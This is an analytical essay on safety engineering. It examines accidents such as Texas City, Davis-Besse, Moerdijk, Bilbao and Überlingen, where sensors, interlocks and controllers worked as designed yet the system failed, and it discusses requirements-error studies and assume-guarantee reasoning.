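Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, points out that nobody can judge whether such effects matter without numbers. A rough calculation suggests that the nine seconds mattered. Over the whole landing roll, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 2.1 metres per second every second. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,820 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, when it had 2,030 metres of runway left. By the time the left gear registered, it needed about 1,490 metres and had only 1,275. The calculation may overstate the benefit of braking early, because brakes grip poorly while the wings still carry much of the weight,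 and braking on one side could have turned the aircraft. Earlier spoilers would have improved the grip.

The interlocks worked as designed, and investigators found the aircraft serviceable, although three of its main tyres were badly worn. The rule was unsafe because it treated an aircraft as still flying unless there was enough weight on both legs or both sets of wheels were turning fast enough. A fast landing on one leg on a wet runway met neither condition, even though the aircraft urgently needed to slow down.

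At Warsaw, the danger in the braking logic came from a threshold that was not crossed, because the left shock absorber had not been compressed. But the tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, and a cockpit display showed this. The investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions and listed the design of the braking system among the things that affected what the crew could do. They concluded that the pilots could still have abandoned the landing and climbed away. Warsaw is therefore best classed as a case in which a reading crossed its limit in time but did not lead to the right response.

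The two landing rules also show why changing a threshold may only exchange one danger for another. The Mars lander accepted a signal from any one leg, because a delay in shutting down its engines could tip it over. The A320 required signals from both legs, because spoilers or reversers that opened in the air could cause a crash. Loosening the A320's rule would increase that danger, and tightening the lander's could delay engine shutdown. A two-leg rule might not have saved the lander anyway, because in the second vacuum-chamber test two of its three legs gave signals that would have registered as touchdowns.

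### How common requirements errors are

Leveson studied five spacecraft losses between 1996 and 1999 that involved software, and found that in most of them the components had operated according to their specifications. The cases were chosen because software played a part, so they cannot show what share of all losses software causes. But some of them look more like ordinary mistakes in carrying out a specification. A Titan rocket put a military satellite into the wrong orbit after an engineer entered an incorrect constant, and the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a file used English units instead of metric ones.

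*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. It classifies 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed in order to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft.

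That supports the idea that requirements are a major source of dangerous errors. But engineers caught these errors before launch, so the study does not show which kinds go undetected and cause losses. Both spacecraft also came from the same laboratory.

Lutz and Mikulski later studied changes to software requirements that followed post-launch anomalies on seven spacecraft, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*. Engineers mostly added requirements for states that the old ones had not covered, either to deal with rare events or to compensate for hardware that had failed or had limitations. The old requirements had rarely been incorrect. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue that engineers keep discovering requirements for many complicated systems during and after deployment. If so, a specification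 written before operation is unlikely to be complete.

The most quoted figures for industrial plants come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide to why control systems go wrong. Its analysis of incidents is unchanged from the first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents by phase of the system's life. The percentages correspond to these numbers of incidents:

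| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

By this count, about two-thirds of the incidents had their primary cause in place before the plant began operating. But HSE did not present the cases as a random sample; it used them to raise awareness of technical causes and to show how firms could have prevented them. Even in a random sample, 15 incidents out of 34 would be compatible with a true share between about 29% and 61%. The incidents also concern control systems in general, so a bad specification here did not necessarily involve software.

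Newer and larger data give a more mixed picture. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* covers 325 accidents in France up to the end of 2012. Analysts searched a national accident database by keyword, then read the summaries and kept cases in which the information-processing part of an automated system, or the absence of one, had caused an accident or made it worse. They also counted mistakes by people supervising a plant from a control room.

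In 275 of these accidents, the processing part of the system or its human supervision went wrong. Hardware played a role in 49% of them and the interface between people and machines in 41%, with some overlap. Monitoring mistakes were a more common direct cause than component failures. These categories do not isolate wrong requirements, so the study cannot confirm or refute HSE's 44%. The large share for hardware does show that broken parts still contribute to many accidents in automated plants. The ministry also warns that its summaries do not always identify technical causes accurately.

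In the same study, accidents involving the processing function made up only about 1% of all industrial accidents recorded at fixed sites between 1992 and 2012, although their average annual number tripled between the first and second halves of that period. In another 50 of the 325 cases, the problem was too little automation. More than half of the accidents involving the processing function happened outside normal operation, such as during maintenance or a restart. A rule written for steady operation, like the one that held the cooling water flow constant in Kletz's reactor, is most likely to be wrong at such times.

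## Normal readings from a plant in danger

A plant can become dangerous while its readings remain acceptable, even if its software has no faults or it has no software at all. The cause may be as simple as a closed valve, too much liquid in a tower or acid corroding steel.

A broken sensor, such as a gauge stuck at 150 °C, is a separate problem. It is a component failure, and a new gauge of the same type will give the right reading. Spare sensors and regular tests are good defences against such failures, but they do not help when a working instrument measures the wrong thing, because an identical replacement set up the same way would give the same misleading reading.

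### Sensors that measure a stand-in

Engineers often can't measure the quantity they care about, or find it cheaper not to, so they measure a stand-in that normally moves with it. For example, they may infer that liquid is flowing because a pump's motor is running, or take the temperature in a pipe as the temperature of the vessel that feeds it. Each stand-in is reliable only under some condition, such as an open valve between the vessel and the pipe. The worst case is an event that endangers the plant and also stops the stand-in from tracking the real quantity.

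*Some Accidents Caused by Simple Mistakes* (Kletz, 1978), a safety newsletter for the British chemical company ICI, describes an explosion involving a closed valve. Operators filled a reactor with glycerol, and a pump circulated it from the reactor's base through a heat exchanger and back. When the glycerol reached 115 °C, a second pump began adding ethylene oxide, which reacts with glycerol and gives off heat. An interlock allowed the second pump to start only if the circulation pump was running and the temperature was between 115 and 125 °C. Below that range the ethylene oxide would not react, and above it the reaction would go too fast.

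One day the operator forgot to open the valve at the base of the reactor. The circulation pump ran against the closed valve, grew hot, and warmed the nearby temperature sensor. The interlock's conditions were met because the motor had power and the sensor showed an acceptable temperature. But the glycerol was not circulating, and had probably never been heated. The ethylene oxide built up without reacting, as in the gradually fed reactor whose thermometer shows the same temperature at 10% and 40% unreacted.

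The pressure in the reactor rose, and the operator correctly took this to mean that the ethylene oxide was not reacting. He guessed that the temperature sensor was reading low and that the mixture needed more heat, so he raised the trip setting and let the indicated temperature climb to 200 °C. When the pressure still did not fall, he checked the valve, found it shut and opened it. Three tons of unreacted ethylene oxide then flowed with the glycerol through the heater and reacted violently, bursting the reactor. The escaping gases exploded. Debris hit a man 160 metres away, and the blast blew another man off the top of a tanker.

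A different instrument would have been enough here. Kletz recommended measuring the temperature in the reactor itself and adding a trip for high pressure. A flow meter would also have revealed the closed valve. The plant had one, with a low-flow alarm, but it was out of order, as it often was. The operators had learned to manage without it because they assumed that the flow would stop only if the circulation pump stopped, and that this would stop the ethylene oxide too.

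The accident is only partly an example of a stand-in, because one instrument was broken, the rising pressure was a true warning, and the indicated temperature did leave its original limits. Kletz judged that raising the trip setting did not in itself cause the explosion, although the original setting would presumably have stopped the feed at 125 °C. The first report blamed the operator for forgetting the valve. Kletz replied that even well-trained people sometimes forget such things, and that the designers might have foreseen this.

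### The falling level at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators had been starting up a 52-metre distillation tower, which separates hydrocarbons by their boiling points. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they filled it almost to the top while the control room's level reading stayed below 100% and fell.

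The level instrument covered only about 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. It contained a displacer, a solid body hanging in the liquid. As the liquid rises around a displacer, buoyancy carries more of its weight, and the instrument converts the change in weight into a level. Once the liquid covers the displacer completely, a further rise doesn't change the buoyancy, which then depends only on the liquid's density.

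Investigators tested the instrument after the explosion. Their results fit a simple formula for a fully covered displacer:

reading = 100% × specific gravity ÷ 0.705

Specific gravity is density relative to water. The cold liquid had a specific gravity of about 0.67, which gives a reading of 95%. When the tower overflowed, the liquid at its base was at about 150 °C and had a specific gravity of about 0.55, which gives a reading of 78%. As the operators heated the tower, the liquid became less dense, so the reading fell even though the level was rising.

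| Time | Reading | Indicated height | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning, after the first filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The operator had reason to trust the falling level reading. In earlier start-ups the level had dropped as liquid moved into other equipment, and he expected it to drop as the tower warmed. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm the reading. He had closed the outlet valve after a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full.

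Liquid began to leave the tower only at 12:59. Draining the tower was the right action, but it came late and at first made matters worse. The hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, so the contents of the tower expanded faster than they drained. At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, and its weight opened three relief valves. The liquid flowed to a vent stack, shot out of the top and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited.

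Several devices were broken. The alarm that failed to sound had worn and misaligned parts, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years. The level instrument, by contrast, responded correctly to the liquid's density. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists it among the instruments that did not operate properly, because its calibration did not suit the liquid. Its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid. A new instrument set up from that sheet would also have misled the operator.

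If the instrument had been correctly calibrated, for a specific gravity of 0.55, its reading would not have falsely fallen. It would have stayed at the top of the scale all morning, because the cooler liquid was denser than that. The operator believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the scale, so a reading at the top might have worried him, but it would have been the same for 4 metres of liquid as for 48.

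A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tower could have shown that the liquid was far too high. At a specific gravity of 0.6, 2.4 metres of liquid adds about 14 kilopascals to the pressure at its base, and 48 metres adds about 280. An error of a fifth in the density would be too small to obscure that difference. Pressure is also an indirect measure of level, but it keeps rising as the tower fills and the danger grows.

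The existing flow meters provided another check. At 10:10 they indicated 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was false because the outlet was shut. Even on these figures, if the flows stayed the same, about 300 cubic metres more liquid entered than left between 10:10 and 12:59, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

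At Texas City, the level in the tower did cross a limit early enough to act on, but this did not lead to the right response. The main high-level alarm, set at 72%, came on at 03:09, ten hours before the explosion, and stayed on throughout. Operators routinely filled the tower past that point during start-ups, so the alarm was not unusual to them. The tower also had no trip to stop the feed at a high level.

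The level instrument had also misled the people who reviewed the tower's relief system. They treated overfilling as not credible, partly because the tower had this instrument and its alarm. Yet specialists knew the danger well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites Henry Kister, an expert on distillation towers, who reviewed 900 tower malfunctions and concluded that faulty level measurement and control were the main causes of high levels.

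In Leveson's reading, few of the accident's causes were random breakdowns, and most of the component failures came from poor maintenance procedures, which were the responsibility of BP's management. That is fair, but repairing the broken devices might still have prevented the explosion. A working backup alarm would have sounded during the night.

### Corrosion below the leak limit

The Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio had a limit on how much reactor coolant could leak from unidentified places. The instruments measured this leakage well enough, and it stayed below the limit while acid ate a hole in the lid of the reactor. The hole was discovered in March 2002. The lid did not burst, and a US Department of Energy summary, *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, calls the incident a near miss.

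Water at about 148 times atmospheric pressure carries heat out of a reactor of this type. The water contains boric acid, whose boron absorbs neutrons and so helps control the nuclear reaction. Nozzles for the control rods passed through the reactor's lid, or head, which was carbon steel 168 millimetres thick. On 5 March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways, which should have been impossible in solid steel.

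They found a cavity of 130 to 190 square centimetres beside the nozzle. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, it went through the full thickness of the carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained there, meant to resist corrosion, not to hold back the coolant. The coolant pushes on an area that size with a force of roughly 20 to 29 tonnes.

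The limit on unidentified leakage was one US gallon (3.8 litres) a minute, and leakage rarely exceeded 20% of that. The main exception began in October 1998, when a change to relief valve piping let more steam escape into the building. Leakage passed the plant's own warning level of 0.75 gallons a minute in April 1999 and fell below 0.3 after repairs in May.

Most of the coolant that did the damage came from a long crack in the nozzle. Escaping coolant flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry boric acid crystals do little harm to steel, but tests had shown that a wet solution could eat away about 100 millimetres a year, at leak rates too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly. At that speed the acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, but the NRC thought the cavity had probably taken several years to form.

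A limit on the leak rate could not prevent this damage, which depended on where the acid collected and how long it stayed there. A slow leak onto bare steel for three years can do more harm than a faster leak onto the floor for a week. The limit suits dangers that grow with the leak rate, such as losing too much coolant.

A stricter rule did cover the danger. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* explains that the plant's licence did not allow it to run with any known leak through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds the coolant in. A cracked nozzle breaks that rule however little it leaks. But the measurements gave only a total for all unidentified leaks, without separating leaks through the metal from leaks at joints, so the plant broke the rule without knowing it.

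There were many other signs. Workers had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Rust and acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors meant to help detect leaks, and the monitors went out of service hundreds of times. Staff moved the monitors' air intakes and installed extra filters, which dealt only with the symptoms. They also found red and brown deposits on the lid, a sign of corroding steel, but attributed them to old leaks from joints above it.

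After the 1999 repairs, the leak rate stayed below its limit of one gallon a minute but remained three to five times as high as its average between 1995 and 1998. An alarm for changes from the plant's own normal rate would have caught this, though staff would still have had to find the source among several possible leaks.

Better instruments might have helped. In 1993 the NRC encouraged the industry to develop more sensitive ways of detecting nozzle leaks, but no plant of this type installed such a system. The surest check was to clean the lid and look at it. In 2000 workers washed it with hot water but left deposits near the centre, and the task force found no record that anyone then checked the steel there. The industry and the regulator had both assumed that inspections would reveal leaking acid long before it did serious damage. Chemical firms often use leaks as early warnings, but Leveson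 argues that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades.

### Controls that hide a decline

A good controller keeps the controlled quantity steady whatever disturbs it. The better it does this, the less anyone can learn about the disturbance from that quantity.

Suppose a reaction gives off 300 kW of heat and a controller holds the vessel at 60 °C by adjusting a cooling valve. When the heat exchanger is clean, it can remove 600 kW with the valve fully open, so the valve stands half open. Scale then builds up inside the exchanger and reduces its capacity. The controller opens the valve to 75% by the time capacity falls to 400 kW, and to 94% by the time it falls to 320 kW. The thermometer reads 60 °C throughout, but spare cooling shrinks from 300 kW to 20 kW.

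If the reaction now speeds up and gives off 400 kW, the valve opens fully, but 80 kW remains in the vessel and the temperature starts to climb. With a clean exchanger, the same surge would have opened the valve only from 50% to 67%.

Information theory gives a precise form of the point. The information that a reading Y carries about a disturbance D is

I(D; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | D)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reading and H(Y | D) is the uncertainty that remains once the disturbance is known. If the controller holds the reading perfectly constant, there is no uncertainty about it, so both terms are zero and the reading carries no information about the disturbance. Real controllers let through small wobbles, which carry a little. Most of the information is in what the controller is doing, in this case the position of the valve.

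David Woods, who studies how people and automated systems cope with trouble, calls the resulting pattern decompensation, after the medical term for a failing heart that compensates for its weakness for a time and then suddenly cannot. In Woods's account, automatic controls first make up for a growing disturbance, which partly hides it from the people in charge. When the controls reach the end of their capacity, the controlled quantity collapses quickly, and people have to work out what is wrong when they have the least time to act. They needed to know earlier how hard the controls were working and how much capacity was left.

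### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet. According to an article in *Flying* magazine, excerpted on a University of Bielefeld website, the automatic throttle reduced the engines almost to zero thrust and then advanced them again, but the outermost engine on the right did not respond. The flight engineer tried and failed to restart it, although the aircraft was well above 30,000 feet, the maximum altitude for a restart.

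With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. The normal remedy is left rudder, but the autopilot did not operate the rudder in cruise, and the captain did not apply any. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, which moved panels on the wings to counter the roll. These panels have less effect at lower speeds, so as the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to keep the wings level.

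For a while the wings stayed nearly level. Then the autopilot reached the limit of how far it could turn the wheel, and the aircraft began to roll to the right anyway. The captain, who wanted to descend, had already switched off the autopilot's control of speed and altitude. By the time he disconnected the autopilot completely, the aircraft was banking steeply. It fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

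The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985* reports peak loads of 4.8 and 5.1 times the force of gravity during the descent. The aircraft suffered major structural damage, but only two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

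The bank angle fits Woods's pattern. It was a late crossing, since the angle became abnormal only when the autopilot could no longer compensate. The crew could have noticed the problem from other evidence, because the airspeed indicator showed the loss of speed throughout and the control wheel was turned far to the left. But the autopilot's success removed the most obvious sign of the problem, while the engine held the captain's attention.

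A warning that the autopilot was nearing its limit could therefore have used the position of the wheel, without a new sensor, and would have alerted the crew that they needed to help. Giving the autopilot control of the rudder would have increased its reserve, but without such a warning it might also have let a larger problem go unnoticed for longer.

Designers can set a limit on a controller's effort as well as on the quantity it controls, but the position of a valve or control wheel is an imperfect measure of how much control remains. With the cooling valve at 75%, a clean exchanger has 150 kW in reserve, but one that has lost a third of its capacity has only 100 kW. Likewise, turning a control wheel further from the same angle has less effect in a slow aircraft than in a fast one. A better measure is the remaining movement multiplied by its present effect, but calculating it requires knowing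 how much the equipment has deteriorated.

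## Protective devices and controllers that each worked and together caused the loss

A protective device can work as designed and still cause an accident if its response to one danger removes the defence against another. Controllers can also endanger a system together when each acts reasonably on a different understanding of the situation. Engineers who check each device or controller separately may find little wrong.

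### The closed gas outlet at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The blast and burning catalyst pellets hit two people working opposite the unit, but nobody died. According to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a summary from the Dutch engineering society KIVI, sections of the reactor landed 250 metres away and other debris as far as 800 metres.

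Operators were restarting the plant after replacing the catalyst, a bed of pellets. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, describes how they flushed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, and then circulated a fresh charge of it to wet the pellets. The next step was to warm the reactor. Leveson, who draws on the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), gives the rest of the sequence:

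1. The warm ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which nobody had expected. The reaction gave off heat and gas, and created hot spots that the reactor's few temperature sensors did not detect.
2. The liquid in a separation vessel connected to the reactor rose above its maximum level.
3. The high level set off an automatic system that closed the gas outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. The system was there to keep liquid out of the flare.
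4. The operators kept heating the reactor. More gas formed, and it could no longer leave through the outlet.
5. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst.

At Moerdijk, the level passed its maximum and the temperature and pressure reached unsafe values, so this was not an accident with normal readings. But the response to the high level removed a defence against high pressure.

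Suppose, for illustration, that the open outlet can carry 3 kg of gas a second and the relief devices can carry 5 kg. Together they can carry 8 kg a second, which is enough for a reaction that produces 6 kg. Once the level trip closes the outlet, only the relief devices remain, and the same reaction would destroy the reactor. The trip therefore shrinks R, the set of states in the containment condition from which protective action can still prevent the loss.

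An open outlet alone might not have saved the reactor. If gas production doubles with every 10 K of warming, it rises from 5 to 8 kg a second within about 7 K. The outlet would have helped most at the start, when it could have held the pressure down while the operators stopped the heating.

The operators had no reason to stop, given their process model. Like the designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They also thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and since no display showed how fast it was warming, they added heat. Engineers had configured the automatic control system for normal running, so it did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe.

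The belief that ethylbenzene was inert had once been correct. KIVI traces it to a 1977 test at 130 °C with the catalyst then in use, which Shell later replaced with an improved one. KIVI's *Boom what happened* reports a talk in which Shell safety engineer Marion den Hollander explained that the company's tests for runaway reactions left out the combination of ethylbenzene and catalyst because people considered the liquid inert. Leveson adds that the new catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion.

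Leveson also criticises the control system for not resetting the level trip automatically, which left the outlet closed. But Britain's safety regulator advises that trips should not reset themselves without good justification. That advice suits a trip that leaves the plant in a safe state, such as one that cuts off steam. At Moerdijk, the tripped state was dangerous while gas was forming. A better trip might have stopped the heating as well as closing the outlet.

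Leveson stresses that no physical control failed before the vessels burst. This is true of the level trip and the relief devices, but they were not the only causes. The reactor had too few temperature sensors, the work instructions were incomplete, and the operators did not use the manual trip switches. Correcting any one of these might have prevented the loss without a change to the level trip.

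### The blocked landing flare at Bilbao

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board hit the runway at Bilbao so hard that its nose gear collapsed. Both pilots had pulled back on their controls to raise the nose, but the flight computers had limited the nose-up movement to prevent a stall. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, describes the landing in *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006).

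A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. In an A320, the pilots' sidesticks send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. With the flaps fully extended, the computers' stall protection took over at an angle of attack of 12° and kept the angle from passing 15°.

In the software of the time, the protection could also act early, on a forecast:

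anticipated angle = actual angle + f × rate of change of the angle

The factor f was 0 until the pilots pulled the sidestick back more than 5°, then rose steadily to 1 at 10°. Engineers had added the forecast so that the protection would act sooner if a pilot manoeuvred violently.

In the last 200 feet (60 metres) of its descent, the aircraft met gusts that pushed it up, then down, then up again. The pilot flying and the captain both pulled back on their sidesticks. The sticks are not linked mechanically, and the computers add their signals. The sum soon exceeded 10°, so f became 1.

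The actual angle of attack never went above 10°, but over the critical second it rose by an average of 3 or 4° a second. Starting from 10°, that gives a forecast of 13 or 14°, above the 12° threshold. With half the weight on the forecast, the result would have been 11.5 or 12°, which does not exceed the threshold. CIAIAC thinks the rate was probably much higher than average for a fraction of a second.

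Once active, the protection kept the nose from rising. The airspeed then fell as the tailwind strengthened, and the computers may have responded by lowering the nose further. To switch the protection off, a pilot had to push the sidestick forward, but a pilot sinking towards a runway would naturally pull it back. The aircraft was descending at 6 metres a second, so it covered the last 50 feet in about two and a half seconds. Selecting full thrust at that height came too late. Twenty-five people were injured, apparently during the evacuation, and the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

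The pilots' commands and the computers' protection were both meant to prevent a crash. In the pilots' process model the aircraft was about to hit the ground and needed more lift, while in the computers' it was about to stall and needed a smaller angle of attack. The protection treated the rapid increase in angle of attack as a sign of a dangerous manoeuvre, though the wind had largely caused it. The rule for activating the protection did not consider the aircraft's height above the ground.

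Airbus tested this explanation by simulation. Its engineers estimated the gusts from the differences between the flight recorder data and an earlier simulation, then fed them into a simulator with the recorded sidestick movements. The simulator reproduced the flight, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the gusts were inferred from that same flight. The simulator could not reproduce the accident with older software that lacked the forecast, which is better evidence.

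Airbus removed the forecast from the A320's protection and made the protection easier to switch off below 200 feet. FlightGlobal reports that the company had modified this part of the software once before. CIAIAC notes that the protection had also prevented a gentle flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown, during a 1999 landing in Canada.

At Bilbao the angle of attack stayed within its limit, and only a calculated forecast of it crossed the protection's threshold. The descent rate set off a warning just before impact, but by then the protection was blocking the obvious response. An earlier decision to climb away, among other measures, might have prevented the accident. CIAIAC adds that the protection would probably not have acted if only one pilot had pulled back on the stick.

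### Two instructions at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. German investigators found no technical defect in either aircraft (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), and each crew was following an instruction to avoid a collision.

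The instructions came from an air traffic controller in Zurich, who was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and from TCAS, which both aircraft carried. TCAS is an onboard system that tracks nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The TCAS computers in two aircraft coordinate their first advice, so that if one crew is advised to climb, the other is advised to descend.

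Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The last minute went as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev begins to descend. TCAS advises it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
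| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either the controller or TCAS alone could have prevented the collision. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have done so if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the point where the aircraft collided. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

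There were four controllers in the systems-theoretic sense, counting TCAS as one:

- **The air traffic controller** received feedback from radar and radio. He saw the Tupolev descending, took the Boeing to be level, and turned to another aircraft because he considered the problem solved. TCAS did not send its advice to the ground, and his radar display updated only every 12 seconds.
- **The Tupolev's crew** had radio instructions, a TCAS display and a view of the Boeing's lights. The captain trusted the controller, who had just told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet. By then it was already descending.
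- **The Boeing's crew** knew that TCAS was telling them to descend. They followed its advice, and reported this as soon as the copilot was back in his seat and the radio channel was free.
- **TCAS** calculated which way each aircraft should go, on the assumption that both crews would obey.

A copilot without an official role in the Tupolev's cockpit twice pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but his colleagues did not act on it. The crew's documents gave mixed guidance. The operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice but also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could read as giving the controller priority.

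TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew went the wrong way, but only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft did not meet these conditions because they were descending together.

The ground system was in a poor state that night. One controller was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to telephone him but could not get through. The BFU still judged the remaining radar service sufficient for safe operation.

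A limit was crossed here too. The required horizontal separation that night was 7 nautical miles (13 kilometres), and the aircraft came closer than that 36 seconds before they collided. There was still time to prevent the collision, but two protective responses began at almost the same moment and cancelled each other.

BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be dangerous. It also recommended developing a way to send TCAS advice to controllers automatically. This data link would correct the controller's process model.

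### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft, and the helicopters were carrying members of the same coalition. A US radar plane (AWACS) was overhead, and its crew's duties included controlling both the fighters and the helicopters. Leveson analyses the case at length in *Engineering a Safer World*.

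In one control loop, the fighter pilots decided whether to fire. Their feedback came from radar, electronic queries that friendly aircraft should answer with a code, their own eyes, and the AWACS. Their process model contained no friendly aircraft in the zone, because the rules required fighters to search it before anyone else entered.

The helicopter crews, however, commonly flew to a base just inside Iraq before the fighters arrived, under an exception to that rule. They believed the AWACS was following their flight. They were also using an identification code meant for Turkey because they did not know that a different one applied in Iraq.

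The AWACS crew could have combined these pictures. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The helicopters stayed on the first controller's radio frequency after crossing the border, so each controller could assume that someone else was responsible for them. The fighters used the second controller's frequency, and their pilots therefore could not hear the helicopters.

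The lead fighter pilot flew past the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered that he could see two helicopters. The leader took this as confirmation that they were Iraqi.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, attributes the shootdown to what he calls practical drift. Each group gradually adapted the written rules to its own work, which caused no trouble while the groups rarely interacted. When they suddenly depended on one another, each expected the others to follow the written rules. Snook's account explains how the process models diverged over time, while Leveson's identifies the missing feedback that allowed the divergence to persist.

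This case is a weaker example than Überlingen of an accident in which the parts worked correctly. The pilot misidentified the helicopters, and a second type of electronic query, which did not depend on the wrong code, got only a brief friendly response. Investigators never fully explained why. A reliable response might have prevented the shootdown even if every misunderstanding had still occurred.

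### What has to be true besides the correctness of each part

An engineer who proves a part correct usually proves that it delivers a guarantee G if its surroundings meet an assumption A. For example, a relief valve keeps the pressure below a given value provided that gas forms no faster than a given rate. When A is false, even a flawless proof doesn't guarantee G.

To show that a system of n parts is safe, someone must prove two more things. Let E describe the outside world, including the weather, the chemicals and the people whom the designers do not control. For every part i, E and the guarantees of the other parts must make its assumption true:

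E and all G_j with j ≠ i ⇒ A_i

And the guarantees together must be enough for safety:

E and G_1 and … and G_n ⇒ the safety constraint

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. If two parts are each guaranteed to behave correctly only as long as the other does, both can misbehave at once without violating either guarantee. Engineers usually rule this out by showing that every assumption holds at the start, and that if every part has met its guarantee up to a given moment, every assumption still holds at the next.

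In all four accidents, a protective measure relied on an assumption that was false at the time:

| Protective measure | Its assumption | What made the assumption false |
|---|---|---|
| Relief devices at Moerdijk | Gas forms no faster than they can release it | An unforeseen reaction, with the main outlet closed by the level trip |
| Stall protection at Bilbao | A fast-rising angle and a hard pull mean that a stall is near | Gusts close to the ground |
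| Descent instruction at Überlingen | The Boeing stays level | The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS |
| TCAS at Überlingen | Both crews follow its advice | The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller |
| Fighters' search of the no-fly zone | No friendly aircraft enters first | The helicopters entered early under an exception |

The fault at Überlingen was the lack of an agreed rule for using the controller's instruction and TCAS together, so a test of either alone would have missed it. A sceptic could still attribute the accidents in this section to ordinary design faults, and Leveson herself says that the protection at Moerdijk had a flawed design.

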